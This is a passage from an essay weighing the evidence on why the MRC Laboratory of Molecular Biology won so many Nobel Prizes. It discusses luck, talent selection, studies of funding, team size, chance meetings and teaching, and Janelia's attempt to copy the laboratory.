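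Going by the reasons on the laboratory's *Nobel Prizes* page, about six of the LMB's twelve prizes rewarded a method, such as DNA sequencing or electron cryo-microscopy. This is only limited evidence that the LMB specialised in new methods, because methods win many chemistry prizes. Schlagberger and colleagues classed nine of the 21 chemistry prizes in their period as prizes for methods, and three of the 21 in medicine. At those rates, about four of the LMB's twelve prizes (nine in chemistry and three in medicine) would be for methods.

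### Could it have been luck?

Suppose that 200 equally good institutes each expect half a prize from thirty years of work, and that prizes fall independently. The number of prizes $N$ at one institute then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events, and the chance of eight or more is

$$P(N\ge 8)=\sum_{k=8}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-0.5}\,0.5^{k}}{k!}\approx 6\times 10^{-8},$$

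or about 6 in 100 million. We picked out the LMB because of its prizes, so the fairer question is how likely it is that any of the 200 would do so well. That chance is about 1 in 80,000. With seven prizes in place of eight, it is about 1 in 5,000. So the LMB was not an ordinary institute that got lucky.

However, the calculation assumes that all institutes are equally likely to win prizes, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that five of the 200 can expect four of the 100 prizes each, while the other 195 share the remaining 80. Each of the five now has a 5% chance of reaching eight, and the chance that at least one of them does is about 23%. These five might be better organised, have better scientists, or work in a field that wins more prizes. The LMB's field did have an advantage. *Ten Simple Rules to Win a Nobel Prize* (Roberts, 2015) points out that biologists can win in medicine and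 also take about half the prizes in chemistry.

Prizes aren't independent either, because one success helps to bring the next. According to the laboratory's *LMB Nobel Prizes* page, the two awards of 1962 established its reputation as a leading international centre, and Sanger thought his first prize had brought him excellent colleagues. In a simple model of this effect, all 200 institutes start out equally good, and an institute that has won $n$ prizes wins more at a rate of $0.29+n$ per thirty years. The average is still half a prize per institute, but the chance that at least one institute reaches eight is now about 1 in 2.

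The numbers in this model are invented, and it does not cover how the LMB began. The laboratory's scientists had done most of the work for the first three prizes before Sanger won in 1958, so an earlier Nobel Prize among them could not have brought them together. After 1958, however, a large lead over other institutes is weak evidence of better organisation, because a modest early lead can grow by itself.

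### Laureates who worked with laureates

Talent also gathers through training. *LMB Nobel Facts* names twelve more laureates who spent time at the laboratory and won prizes that the laboratory does not claim. Elizabeth Blackburn was a doctoral student there, seven others held postdoctoral positions, three were visitors, and John Gurdon was on the staff for eleven years. Some of them were not really trainees. Karplus, for example, already ran a research group at Harvard when he visited in 1969.

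Twelve prizewinners would be remarkable out of 500 people but much less so out of 5,000, and the laboratory's list does not include the number of people who passed through. Janelia's description of the LMB includes a comparison that doesn't depend on prizes. When it was compiled, twelve of the scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had been postdocs at the LMB and four had earned doctorates there, far more than at any other institution outside the United States.

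Roberts, who won a Nobel Prize in 1993 and had twice visited the LMB, jokingly advises ambitious scientists to work for a past laureate or, better still, a future one. Several people at the LMB worked with future laureates. Köhler worked with Milstein before either had a prize, and Sulston and Horvitz joined the worm project decades before Brenner won his. They can't have chosen these colleagues for their Nobel Prizes, but they could have chosen them for their reputations, since Brenner was already well known in the 1960s.

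Laureates may teach younger scientists which problems are worth attempting. Levitt wrote, in a passage quoted by Technology Networks, that Perutz had influenced him more than anyone else. But able students also seek out able supervisors, and those supervisors pick the best applicants. This selection would link laureates to one another in the same way even if no teaching took place. Harvard's record suggests that selection matters. Of the 155 laureates that Schlagberger and colleagues traced, 14 took their doctorates at Harvard, more than anywhere else, but only four did their prize-winning work there.

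Connections may also help people win prizes without helping them make discoveries. Laureates can nominate others, and Roberts describes scientists who pester them for nominations, though he thinks this backfires. A scientist with several laureates as colleagues doesn't need to lobby for a nomination. We should therefore be a little wary of prize counts as a measure of science at a place like the LMB, although its main discoveries were clearly important.

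### Hollingsworth's 200 organisations

The best-known attempt to compare research organisations systematically is by the American historian J. Rogers Hollingsworth. *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science* (Hollingsworth, 2002) draws on case studies of about 200 organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. He and his colleagues wanted to know why some organisations repeatedly made major biomedical discoveries while others made few or none.

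He defined a major discovery as one that gives scientists in several fields a new way of thinking about an important problem. To avoid relying on a single committee, he counted work that had won a Nobel Prize or one of several others, such as the Lasker and Crafoord prizes. For the years up to 1940, he also counted work that had come close to winning, including work that the Nobel committees had shortlisted. He credited a discovery to every organisation where a scientist had done work directly connected with it. Under this rule, Ramakrishnan's work on the ribosome would count for his previous employer in the United States as well as for the LMB.

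Hollingsworth found that organisations that made many discoveries were free to choose their own staff and fields and could move quickly into new areas. They employed scientists from a moderately wide range of fields and got them to talk to each other often, for instance at journal clubs and over meals. Their leaders had a sense of where science was going, and could criticise people rigorously while still encouraging them. Organisations did worse if they had strong departmental boundaries, a lot of bureaucracy, or staff so diverse that they could no longer understand each other. These problems were worse in very large organisations, which rarely made major discoveries.

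His team also studied a control group of organisations with excellent reputations but few major discoveries, including laboratories there run by members of national academies. This gave him a chance to notice whether the less successful places also had lively lunches and inspiring leaders. Participants' recollections of the LMB offer no such comparison.

Much of this matches the LMB of the 1960s, with its canteen, light administration and mixture of physicists, chemists and geneticists. But Hollingsworth lists central control of budgets among the things that hamper discovery, and the LMB's leaders have always held the money centrally. Pelham considered this one of the lab's main strengths. Perhaps central budgets do harm only where the people who hold the money also choose the research. Hollingsworth puts central control of budgets and of research under the same heading, hierarchy and bureaucracy,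 so a founder can't tell from the list which one to avoid.

The method also has problems. The researchers already knew which organisations had succeeded when they judged how well people there communicated, and so did the scientists they interviewed. Some of the categories are also nearly circular. For example, Hollingsworth recommends moderate diversity and warns against "hyperdiversity", which he defines as diversity so great that people can't communicate effectively across fields, so a founder can't tell in advance how much diversity is too much.

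### Rockefeller and the other champions

Only six organisations had so many major discoveries that Hollingsworth called them national champions:

- Rockefeller University in New York, which led the list;
- the Pasteur Institute in Paris;
- the University of Cambridge;
- the California Institute of Technology;
- Harvard's College of Arts and Sciences;
- the Johns Hopkins University School of Medicine.

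The LMB has no entry of its own. Four of the six institutions teach undergraduates or medical students on a large scale, so repeated success does not require freedom from teaching. The counts are not adjusted for the number of scientists, which favours larger institutions and makes Rockefeller's lead more impressive. According to Hollingsworth, Rockefeller made more major biomedical discoveries than all of Germany's Kaiser Wilhelm and Max Planck Institutes combined.

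Rockefeller, which began in 1901 as a research institute, resembles the LMB more closely than the other institutions that lead the prize counts. Its founders insisted on independence from any university so that well-paid scientists, supported by an endowment, could spend all their time on research. It had no academic departments. Its scientific advisers had wanted to attach it to a university, but the laymen paying for it overruled them.

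Its hiring was much less deliberate. Senior American professors would not give up secure posts for an untested institute, and people warned young scientists to stay away. Simon Flexner, the first director, therefore hired people from outside the American academic establishment, including Karl Landsteiner from Austria, Alexis Carrel from France and Hideyo Noguchi from Japan. Several were Jewish, at a time of strong antisemitism. Hollingsworth thinks the institute benefited from having to recruit outsiders, because people with experience of several cultures and disciplines found it easier to combine ideas.

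It is at least as plausible that Flexner found excellent scientists whom other employers undervalued. The LMB may have benefited similarly. By Pelham's count, nine of its first fifteen laureates came from outside the United Kingdom. If this explanation is right, both places succeeded partly through a selection effect, but a founder can try to reproduce it by looking for good people whom other institutes have overlooked.

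Hollingsworth then recommended heavy investment in small, nimble, interdisciplinary institutes. His examples included Rockefeller, the Salk Institute and the Santa Fe Institute, which reported the proposal. His list of champions only partly supports this recommendation, since most of them are universities. A large university can contain many small groups, and the size of the group or department may be what matters, not the size of the whole organisation.

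### Small groups in two newer fields

Heinze, Shapira and colleagues (2009) studied individual groups in *Organizational and institutional influences on creativity in scientific research*. They asked experts to name highly creative work in nanotechnology and human genetics, and received more than 400 nominations from 185 people. They combined these with lists of prizewinners, chose twenty cases and carried out 44 interviews.

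The groups typically had six to eight members, including students, at the time of their main result, and some had only two or three. Heinze and colleagues judged that small size was highly influential in fifteen of the twenty cases and somewhat influential in four more. They thought small groups helped mainly because leaders can keep doing research themselves and give their students more attention.

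Core funding was highly important in eight cases and had some influence in seven. But six of the scientists had won large personal awards early in their careers, which gave them similar freedom without a block grant to their institute. Eleven of the twenty results came from universities and four from industrial laboratories. Heinze and colleagues say that some university researchers combined many small grants and used the money imaginatively.

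The interviews also suggest how a canteen might help research. Groups mostly discussed the details of their own problem with specialists at other institutions, while colleagues in the same building were useful for skills the group lacked. One scientist at an industrial laboratory recalled coming back from lunch with "a thousand ideas", because everyone worked on something slightly different but close enough to discuss. A canteen would presumably be less useful if everyone in it had the same expertise.

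However, all twenty cases were successes, as were the LMB's discoveries, so they don't show how many unsuccessful groups were also small. Half the results came from early-career scientists, who tend to have small groups anyway. Several groups grew considerably after their success, so a researcher who measured them five years later might have concluded that large groups are more creative. Heinze and colleagues acknowledge that they could not completely separate the effects of context from those of individual talent.

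They also summarise an older study that included ordinary groups. In the 1970s, Frank Andrews and his colleagues surveyed more than 1,200 research groups in six countries for UNESCO. Performance per person dropped markedly once a group had more than four to six members, especially in academic natural science, and quality fell more than quantity. This is better evidence for small groups than the twenty cases are. It is still a correlation, and laboratories have changed a good deal since 1979, but the finding is consistent with practice at the LMB, where most group leaders supervise four to eight people.

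### Freedom from state control

Hollingsworth also argued that organisations make fewer breakthroughs in countries where the state closely controls which fields they enter, whom they appoint and how they divide their money. Heinze, von der Heyden and Pithan (2020), in *Institutional environments and breakthroughs in science*, tested this on science laureates from 1901 to 2017. They classed state control as strong in France and Germany and weak in Britain and the United States. They recorded where each laureate took their highest degree, did the prize-winning work and was employed at the time of the award.

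Since the middle of the twentieth century, Britain and the United States together have had two to three times as many laureates per capita as France and Germany together. The gap was widest in medicine. But scientists in the countries with weak state control did not reach their prize-winning results any sooner. This counts slightly against the theory that state control holds scientists back, because we might expect it to slow them down as well.

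The comparison has only two countries on each side, so almost any other difference between the two sides could explain the gap. The United States overtook Germany in the 1930s, when the Nazis were driving scientists out, and language, wealth and two world wars also matter. When Heinze and colleagues allowed for income per head, Britain moved much closer to France and Germany, so the result is weaker for Britain, the LMB's home, than for the United States.

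Britain's record suggests another explanation for part of the LMB's success. Claudius Gros found that Britain has won Nobel Prizes at a very high and nearly constant rate per head (Goethe University Frankfurt, *For how long will the USA remain the Nobel Prize leader?*). A good British laboratory might therefore have expected more than its share of prizes, whatever its location or management. It may also have had fewer rivals for staff than an American one. Heinze's group at the University of Wuppertal (2026) found that a smaller proportion of research institutions in Europe than in North America produced a first laureate during the twentieth century, and inferred that competition for the best minds is weaker in Europe.

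### Success without the features, and the features without success

Several successful institutes have done without things that people at the LMB considered essential. By Janelia's account, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, on Long Island, has no tenure and gets about 80% of its money from outside sources. Its groups range from two people to twenty. It still ranked first of 74 American institutes in The Scientist's *Cold Spring Harbor Tops Among Independent Labs*, which compared how often other researchers cited each institute's papers. The Carnegie Institution's embryology department, in Baltimore, has five-year renewable appointments and raises half its money outside. Like the LMB, though, it keeps its groups small, with at most eight researchers besides the leader, and all its large equipment is communal. Bell Labs was part of a telephone company, and six of the laureates in Schlagberger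 and colleagues' study did their prize-winning work there.

These institutes are good evidence that an institute can do excellent research without permanent jobs or a single funder that pays for nearly everything. However, this evidence comes from citations rather than Nobel Prizes, and the institutes may have had other advantages.

Many institutes have some of the LMB's features but no comparable record. In *Key attributes of successful research institutes* (2023), Bradke, Maartens and Teichmann draw on decades of experience as group leaders and reviewers. They describe internal funding and little or no teaching as the usual philosophy of research institutes, not as special to the LMB. They credit the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which has generous core funding, with three Nobel Prizes. None of the 74 American institutes was a teaching organisation, and only a few matched the big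 universities in citations, so freedom from teaching may help but clearly isn't enough.

Bradke and colleagues also describe successful institutes that review their research in opposite ways. The LMB and the Max Planck institutes review groups individually, whereas the Wellcome Sanger Institute, near Cambridge, reviews whole programmes. The better choice depends on the kind of science. Reviewing programmes suited the Sanger Institute's part in the Human Genome Project, which needed many groups to pursue a single goal.

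### Why more comparisons would not be enough

The features tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If most institutes without teaching also have core funding, comparing them with universities can't show which of the two matters. Five features that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and Hollingsworth's six champions can represent at most six of them. If the features are complementary, finding out which depend on which would require examples of many combinations, including unsuccessful ones.

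Some of the features also result from success, as they did at the LMB. A survey that found more workshops at successful institutes would therefore not show whether the workshops or the success came first.

Heinze and colleagues' case studies suggest one way to account for differences in talent by comparing the same researcher in different places. But scientists don't move at random moments. For example, simply comparing the years before and after Ramakrishnan's move would credit the LMB with progress he had already made in the United States.

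## Experiments and natural experiments on single features

In a better comparison, scientists' ability and ambition would not determine who gets a feature. Researchers can assign the feature at random, as in a drug trial, or look for a natural experiment, in which circumstances expose similar people to different conditions. Nobody seems to have done either for a whole institute like the LMB, but economists and management researchers have tested some of the features it offers, mostly on university scientists. Where they could not randomise, they usually compared people with similar records.

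### Howard Hughes investigators

Two large American funders pay biologists in very different ways. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, mainly gives grants for particular projects. These typically last three to five years, and reviewers rarely forgive failure at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), the charity that runs Janelia, also supports selected scientists, called investigators, at their own universities. It picks people instead of projects, appoints them for about five years, usually renews the appointment at least once, and lets them drop ideas that aren't working.

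*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won early-career prizes but still needed other grants, especially from the NIH. The HHMI scientists had better records to begin with, so Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled them, and dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group. They then compared how much each group's output changed.

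By their preferred estimate, HHMI support raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. The HHMI scientists and the comparison group had similar results for about three years after the appointments and diverged only after four or five, so a funder who judged the programme at three years would have seen no benefit.

HHMI's investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the investigators were taking bigger risks. But the investigators published about 39% more papers overall, so the increase doesn't mean that a larger share of their papers did this badly. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different methods. Their choice of topics is better evidence of exploration. The keywords on their papers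 overlapped with those on their earlier work about 10% less than the prizewinners' did.

HHMI's support was long-term but not permanent. It dropped 15.5% of investigators at the first review and 28.3% of the rest at the second, so about four in ten had lost their support after two terms. Past productivity clearly affected the decision only at the second review. HHMI's system was stricter than the trust-based approach Perutz described, and possibly stricter than the LMB's own reviews.

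The main weakness of the study is that HHMI chose its investigators carefully. Nintil, a blog that examined the study in detail, calculated that the investigators had 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the prizewinners before the award, and 2.65 times as many over their whole careers. HHMI's judges studied the finalists' work and plans closely, whereas Azoulay and colleagues had to predict the judges' choices from measures such as paper counts, grants and age. Their model explained only about 16% of the variation in who was chosen. If the judges could identify people who were about to make a breakthrough, the study's estimate of HHMI's effect would include breakthroughs that would have happened anyway.

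A simpler calculation, which doesn't reweight the prizewinners, gives a 43% increase in top-1% papers. Azoulay and colleagues preferred the higher figure because HHMI's scientists may have been on a different trajectory from the prizewinners before their appointment. Both methods are reasonable, but their results differ too much for a founder to rely on either number.

Even if HHMI did cause the improvement, the length of its funding may not be the reason. HHMI also gave its investigators about $1 million a year, according to Nintil, whereas the average NIH project grant paid $225,000 a year in direct costs in 2007. It let them change topic, had eminent reviewers give them detailed feedback, and required them to spend 75% of their time on research. So the study tests the combined effect of several features, including long-term funding, free choice of questions and some protection from teaching.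 HHMI's scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded ones.

The setting resembles the LMB in that many of the investigators were elite molecular and cell biologists, but they worked in universities and typically led groups of 10 to 25 people, far larger than the LMB's. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of early-career prizes, an average of 1.13 each, compared with 0.23 for the prizewinners in the comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues think that adventurous young scientists probably sought out the HHMI investigators' laboratories. If so, part of the programme's benefit came through recruitment, as Sulston's remark about academic careers suggests it did at the LMB.

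The NIH runs a similar programme, the Director's Pioneer Award, which lasts only five years. Nintil reviewed an official evaluation in which 94 experts rated the best papers of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006. The winners did about as well as HHMI investigators and better than finalists who narrowly missed the award. This suggests that support beyond five years may add little for scientists of this calibre. But the winners had slightly better citation records than the finalists before the award, so selection may again explain part of their advantage over the finalists.

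About 80% of the unsuccessful applicants did at least some of the proposed research anyway, and 24% did all of it. Scientists can also redirect money from an ordinary grant. In 1980 NIH reviewers urged Mario Capecchi to drop his plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put most of his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. Capecchi wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he had failed, and we don't hear from scientists who took the same risk and did fail.

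The evaluation also found that a random set of ordinary NIH grants with the same total budget would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most cases, more citations in total. So giving a few people a lot of money makes sense mainly for a funder who wants a small number of outstanding results and will accept fewer results overall.

### Longer grants and competitive grants

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, separated the length of funding from everything else HHMI offers. They asked 4,175 American professors to imagine receiving a grant with a randomly assigned size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and length, from two to ten years. Each professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would make possible from a list of five that included riskier projects, faster work and new directions.

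Longer grants did not make the professors more willing to take risks on average, but Myers and Tham estimate that doubling the length of a grant raised the share choosing riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. This fits the idea that long funding encourages risk-taking more when scientists also have job security. The explanation is plausible, because a ten-year grant gives little security to someone who may lose their job in three years. An institute that copied the LMB's long funding but employed its scientists on short contracts might therefore benefit much less from it.

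The other effects were small. When the length of a grant doubled, the share of professors who wanted to work faster fell by about four percentage points. Asked separately, they would give up only about $57,000, or 7% of an average grant, for an extra year. They probably expected to win other grants later. At the LMB one funder provides most of the money, so the length of that funding should matter more.

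Larger grants made the professors more likely to expand existing projects. They also seemed to make them less likely to try new directions, though this effect was less clear. Both findings fit Sulston's memory of limited space and resources at the LMB.

Myers and Tham's survey asked about hypothetical funding, and a professor who chooses "riskier projects" may not go on to start one. Only 3.3% of the people contacted completed the survey, though their publication and grant records were similar to those of people who didn't reply. Myers and Tham also couldn't assign tenure at random, so tenured professors may differ from untenured ones in other ways, such as reputation. The study does test grant length on its own, which the HHMI comparison can't do. But it covers professors in all academic fields, including the humanities, who have many possible funders, so its setting is quite different from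 the LMB's.

Japanese universities give professors some block funding, which does not depend on a proposal, and the professors also compete for project grants. In *Funding model and creativity in science* (2018), Wang, Lee and Walsh surveyed 1,399 of these professors about how a particular paper was funded. They then scored the paper's novelty by whether it cited combinations of journals that other papers rarely cite together.

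Wang and colleagues found that competitively funded papers, meaning those from projects that got at least a quarter of their money from outside the researchers' own institutions, were more novel than block-funded ones by about a sixth of a standard deviation. They had expected competitive grants to make research more conventional. For assistant professors, however, competitively funded papers were less novel than block-funded ones by a similar amount. The same was true for women, though women led only 5% of the papers. The researchers suggest that reviewers are less open to unusual ideas from people with low status.

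This result is only a correlation, and researchers with bold ideas may be better at winning grants. Wang and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by comparing projects that went to plan with projects that changed course, but they admit this required "perhaps heroic assumptions". Japanese block funding is also a poor stand-in for the LMB's core funding. A typical chair (a full professor with a few junior colleagues) received about $25,000 a year for research, whereas the LMB's 2018 budget works out at almost £700,000 a year for each of its 55 or so groups, including shared services. At most, the study tests whether a small unconditional allowance helps people try new ideas.

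European evidence also favours younger scientists. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a study by Veugelers and colleagues of competitive grants from the European Research Council. Early-career winners were more likely than unsuccessful applicants to do risky research afterwards, but the grants had no such effect on senior scientists. Here too, the winners may already have differed from the unsuccessful applicants.

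This seems to contradict Myers and Tham, who found that only tenured professors would take more risks. Both findings could hold if a young scientist gains more from getting a grant at all, while a scientist with a secure job gains more from extra years on it. The LMB offers new group leaders both benefits by giving them their own group and six years. None of these studies has tested that combination on young scientists.

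### Small groups

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The data on their project page, *Small Teams Disrupt*, include 5 million American patents and 16 million GitHub software projects. They found that small teams tend to produce work that replaces what came before, while large teams tend to develop existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when they compared the same people's work in smaller and larger teams, so differences in who joins small teams don't fully explain it.

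Their measure of disruption uses citations. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later scientists should cite it without citing the work it built on. AcaWiki's *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, a summary of the study, describes the calculation:

$$D=\frac{n_i-n_j}{n_i+n_j+n_k}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_j$ is the number that cite both, and $n_k$ is the number that cite only its references. A score of 1 means that every later paper counted cites the paper but none of its references.

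The score depends on how many references a paper has and how often other papers cite them. Suppose that 60 later papers cite a new discovery but not its sources, 20 cite both, and 20 cite only the sources. The score is $(60-20)/100=0.4$. If the discovery paper also cited a standard method that 900 other papers cite, the score would fall to $40/1000=0.04$, although the discovery would be the same.

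This matters for team size because papers with more authors may also have more references, as they did in Wang and colleagues' Japanese data, and because teams and reference lists have both grown over time. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, took this into account when they reanalysed the relationship between disruption and team size. They found that the relationship was remarkably small, and that beyond about eight authors larger teams scored slightly higher on disruption.

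Another measure, novelty, gives the opposite result throughout. In the Japanese study, papers with more authors were more novel, even after Wang and colleagues allowed for the length of the reference list. Both results could be true, because a large team can combine unusual sources without making earlier work obsolete. But the two measures would lead a founder who wants "creative" research to opposite choices about team size.

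The sociologist John Walsh, one of Wang's co-authors, told The Conversation that the effect Wu and colleagues found is already visible in teams of one to ten people. He said small teams take more chances because they risk less money and fewer careers. The LMB's groups are in that range, but Wu and colleagues counted the names on each paper, not the members of a research group. Two people in a group of thirty can write a paper together. An author list can also leave people out, as Sanger's did with his assistant Biddy Segall. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned scientists to groups of different sizes and followed them for long enough to compare their discoveries.

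The study also tests small team size without the connections between groups that the LMB valued. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans and his colleagues advise funders to support many "smaller and largely disconnected efforts", so that at least some succeed. The LMB put its small groups in one building and encouraged them to talk. If groups that talk a lot develop similar ideas, conversations in the canteen could undo some of the benefit of having many groups.

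### Chance meetings

No experiment seems to have randomly assigned canteens to research institutes. But a canteen is supposed to work by bringing people from different groups together, and researchers have tested that step directly.

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) studies laboratories that had to move during the removal of asbestos from the Jussieu campus in Paris. Limited space restricted where they could go, so some ended up beside neighbours they hadn't chosen. Laboratories that became neighbours were 3.5 times as likely to do research together. Most of the effect came from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. Moving apart did not reduce collaboration between laboratories that had already been neighbours, which suggests that they needed to be close to find each other but not to keep working together.

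The new neighbours produced more high-quality and more low-quality work together. Catalini argues that when working together is easy, scientists take on weaker projects but also put more effort into good ones. The neighbours also grew more alike in their topics and the literature they cited, which supports the worry about connected groups.

Jussieu resembles the LMB more than most of the settings here do, because it is a European campus where publicly funded laboratories from many fields sit side by side, but it is much larger and its scientists belonged to a university. The study tests proximity largely on its own, but neighbours share corridors, seminars and sometimes equipment, so it can't show how much a shared lunch would add. The campus managers also had some say in where laboratories went.

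*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment at Harvard Medical School. Scientists interested in a new grant had to attend an information session, and the researchers randomly assigned them to sessions. Each session included 90 minutes in which the scientists shared ideas. Pairs who attended the same session were 75% more likely to apply for the grant together.

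In absolute terms the increase was small, from 0.16% of pairs to 0.28%, or 12 more pairs in every 10,000. How much this matters depends on how many people could meet. The LMB's 420 researchers form about 88,000 possible pairs, so the same increase would mean about 106 extra collaborations. Its 55 or so group leaders form only 1,485 pairs, which would mean about two. A canteen brings the same people together every day, so its effect could be much larger than one session's, or it could fade once people know each other. Boudreau and colleagues' experiment isolates the effect of meeting, but in a huge medical school where many scientists had never met.

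Applying for a grant together is only an early step towards a discovery. In *Engineering Serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) studied later outcomes. They randomly varied which scientists could meet at a medical research symposium, recorded conversations with wearable sensors, and tracked 15,817 pairs for six years. Scientists who talked and had some interests in common went on to write 1.2 more papers together. But those from the same field later cited each other less, which may be a sign of rivalry. These results fit the LMB's mixture of people who worked on related problems with different methods, although they come from a single event rather than a shared workplace.

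Founders sometimes remove walls to get people talking. In *The impact of the 'open' workspace on human collaboration*, Bernstein and Turban (2018) used sensors and message records to follow employees at two large American companies before and after they moved to open-plan offices. Face-to-face interaction fell by about 70%, and electronic communication rose. Neither company had a comparison group that kept its walls, so other changes could have contributed, but the fall was so large at both companies that it is hard to dismiss.

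Corporate offices are very different from laboratories, where people have to get up and use equipment. Open-plan offices are also quite unlike the LMB's canteen. People choose to go to a canteen when they are ready for a break, but in an open office they can't get away from each other, and they may put on headphones and send messages instead of talking. The result is therefore compatible with Catalini's, but it counts against the idea that any building that makes people more visible to each other will make them talk more.

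### Shared equipment

The evidence on shared workshops is limited. The best natural experiments are about access to research materials, which scientists shared between institutions rather than within one.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) studied the effect of easier access to genetically engineered mice. In the late 1990s the NIH negotiated agreements that relaxed patent restrictions on academic use of some of these mice but not others. Research building on the newly available mice increased relative to research on the others, and it spread in more varied directions.

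Furman and Stern (2011) found something similar in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, a study of public collections of cells and other biological materials. Some materials entered these public collections because a whole private collection moved there, not because anyone had chosen the most promising ones. Scientists then cited the papers linked to those materials more than they otherwise would have.

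Both studies are from the life sciences and isolate the effect of access reasonably well. They support the LMB's practice of letting everyone use the instruments. But they don't show whether a founder should hire engineers, because nobody in them built anything. Broad's X-ray tube is still better evidence for hiring them, though it is a single case. The studies also don't test Perutz's belief that sharing a machine gets people talking. The LMB's move in 2013 presumably changed which groups shared equipment rooms, so someone with the old and new floor plans could try Catalini's method there.

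### Freedom from teaching

There is even less evidence on teaching. A good test would be to relieve randomly chosen scientists of teaching for several years and compare their discoveries with those of colleagues who kept teaching, but nobody seems to have done this.

The professors in Myers and Tham's survey worked about 50 hours a week and spent 39% of that, or about 19 hours, on research. At the 75% that HHMI requires, their research time would nearly double to about 37 hours. But teaching didn't take up all their remaining time, since raising money alone took 9% of their week. HHMI also provides money and freedom along with the time, so Azoulay and colleagues' results don't isolate the effect of the extra hours.

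Teaching may also improve research. *Graduate Students' Teaching Experiences Improve Their Methodological Research Skills* (Feldon, Peugh and colleagues, 2011) compared research proposals that 95 science and engineering students wrote at the start and end of an academic year. Those who taught as well as doing research improved more at forming testable hypotheses and designing experiments. The students weren't randomly assigned to teach, and the study measured proposals over one year rather than Nobel-winning research. It tests teaching on its own, but on beginners in universities, while the LMB's rule mattered most for established scientists like Sanger. Klug, also established, thought that teaching had helped him, though.

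### Ranking the evidence

The canteen had the weakest support in the histories of the LMB's discoveries, but the kind of meeting it encourages has the best experimental support. This is partly because meetings are easy to study. Boudreau and colleagues needed 90 minutes of each scientist's time. Giving 100 randomly chosen scientists HHMI-sized support for ten years would cost about $1 billion, and a funder would then have to wait to see what they discovered. So the table below ranks features by how well researchers have shown that they have some effect, not by how much they matter. If the ranking considered only evidence on important research results, long-term funding would come first, because the HHMI study at least counts highly cited papers.

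| Rank | Feature | Best evidence | What it supports | Alone or combined | Distance from the LMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common canteen | Experiment by Boudreau and colleagues; natural experiment by Catalini | Meetings and proximity start collaborations | Mostly alone | Fairly close for Catalini, but neither studied a canteen |
| 2 | Long-term core funding | Matched comparison by Azoulay and colleagues | More highly cited papers, by an uncertain amount | Combined with more money, freedom and research time | Close in field, but larger groups in universities |
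| 3 | Shared workshops and instruments | Natural experiment by Murray and colleagues | Access to materials leads to more varied research | Alone | Far, with no workshop or engineers |
| 4 | Small independent groups | Correlations by Wu and colleagues | Papers with fewer authors score as more disruptive, on a disputed measure | Size alone, without independence | Far, since it counts authors in all fields |
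| 5 | No teaching duties | No direct test of established scientists | Very little in either direction | Only as part of HHMI's package | Close in field, but in universities |

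## Institutes that copied the laboratory

Institutes modelled on the LMB can help show what happens when a founder adopts most of its arrangements at once, which studies of single features can't do. If the LMB's arrangements caused its success and would work elsewhere, a faithful copy should also do unusually well. But there are few copies, and their founders all changed something, so a good or bad result could come from the changes.

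The most deliberate copy is Janelia, which HHMI opened in 2006 on a rural campus 55 kilometres from Washington, DC. Its founding director, Gerald Rubin, had done his doctorate at the LMB under Brenner. In Harvard Magazine's *The Janelia Experiment*, he joked that he could say where the planners had stolen each idea. Brenner later spent part of his time at Janelia as a senior research fellow, according to Bio-IT World's *Brenner on Janelia Farm* (2013). Janelia's leaders therefore knew the LMB first-hand and did not have to rely on Perutz's essay.

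### What Janelia copied and what it left out

Rubin's other main model was Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, where scientists invented the transistor. Physics Today's *New Hughes Center a Biological Reflection of the Old Bell Labs* (2004) described Janelia as an attempt to recreate Bell Labs in biology. Rubin thought Bell Labs and the LMB worked in similar ways, although a telephone monopoly funded the first and a research council the second. Janelia lists the principles its planners found in both: small groups, leaders who do experiments themselves, internal funding, excellent support facilities, limited tenure, and a high value on originality and collegiality. When the campus opened, HHMI added that both institutions had judged their own people instead of relying on outside experts.

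Parts of this reading of the LMB are doubtful. Brenner recalled that visiting committees did assess the laboratory, although they judged groups and not individuals. "Limited tenure" is also misleading. Harvard Magazine explained that both models had high turnover, but at the LMB the people who came and went were mostly postdocs and visitors. Perutz, Sanger, Klug and Henderson stayed for decades, whereas Janelia made its group leaders move on as well.

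Rubin limited groups to six people, taking the idea of small groups further than the LMB did. He argued that nobody has meaningful dealings with more than about 20 others, so members of a 20-person group will never talk to neighbouring groups. According to Janelia Research Campus' *Lead a lab at Janelia*, new group leaders can now hire two scientists, and four after their first five years. Group leaders do not teach, and HHMI pays for all their research. Expert staff run shared facilities for instrument making, software development, electron microscopy and much else. The campus has a cafeteria with good, cheap food and a pub that serves tea and coffee during the day.

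Janelia therefore has all five features on the conventional list. It lacks tenure and a neighbouring university. The planners chose a remote site to protect the campus from ordinary academic habits, and Janelia runs conferences and visitor programmes to make up for the isolation.

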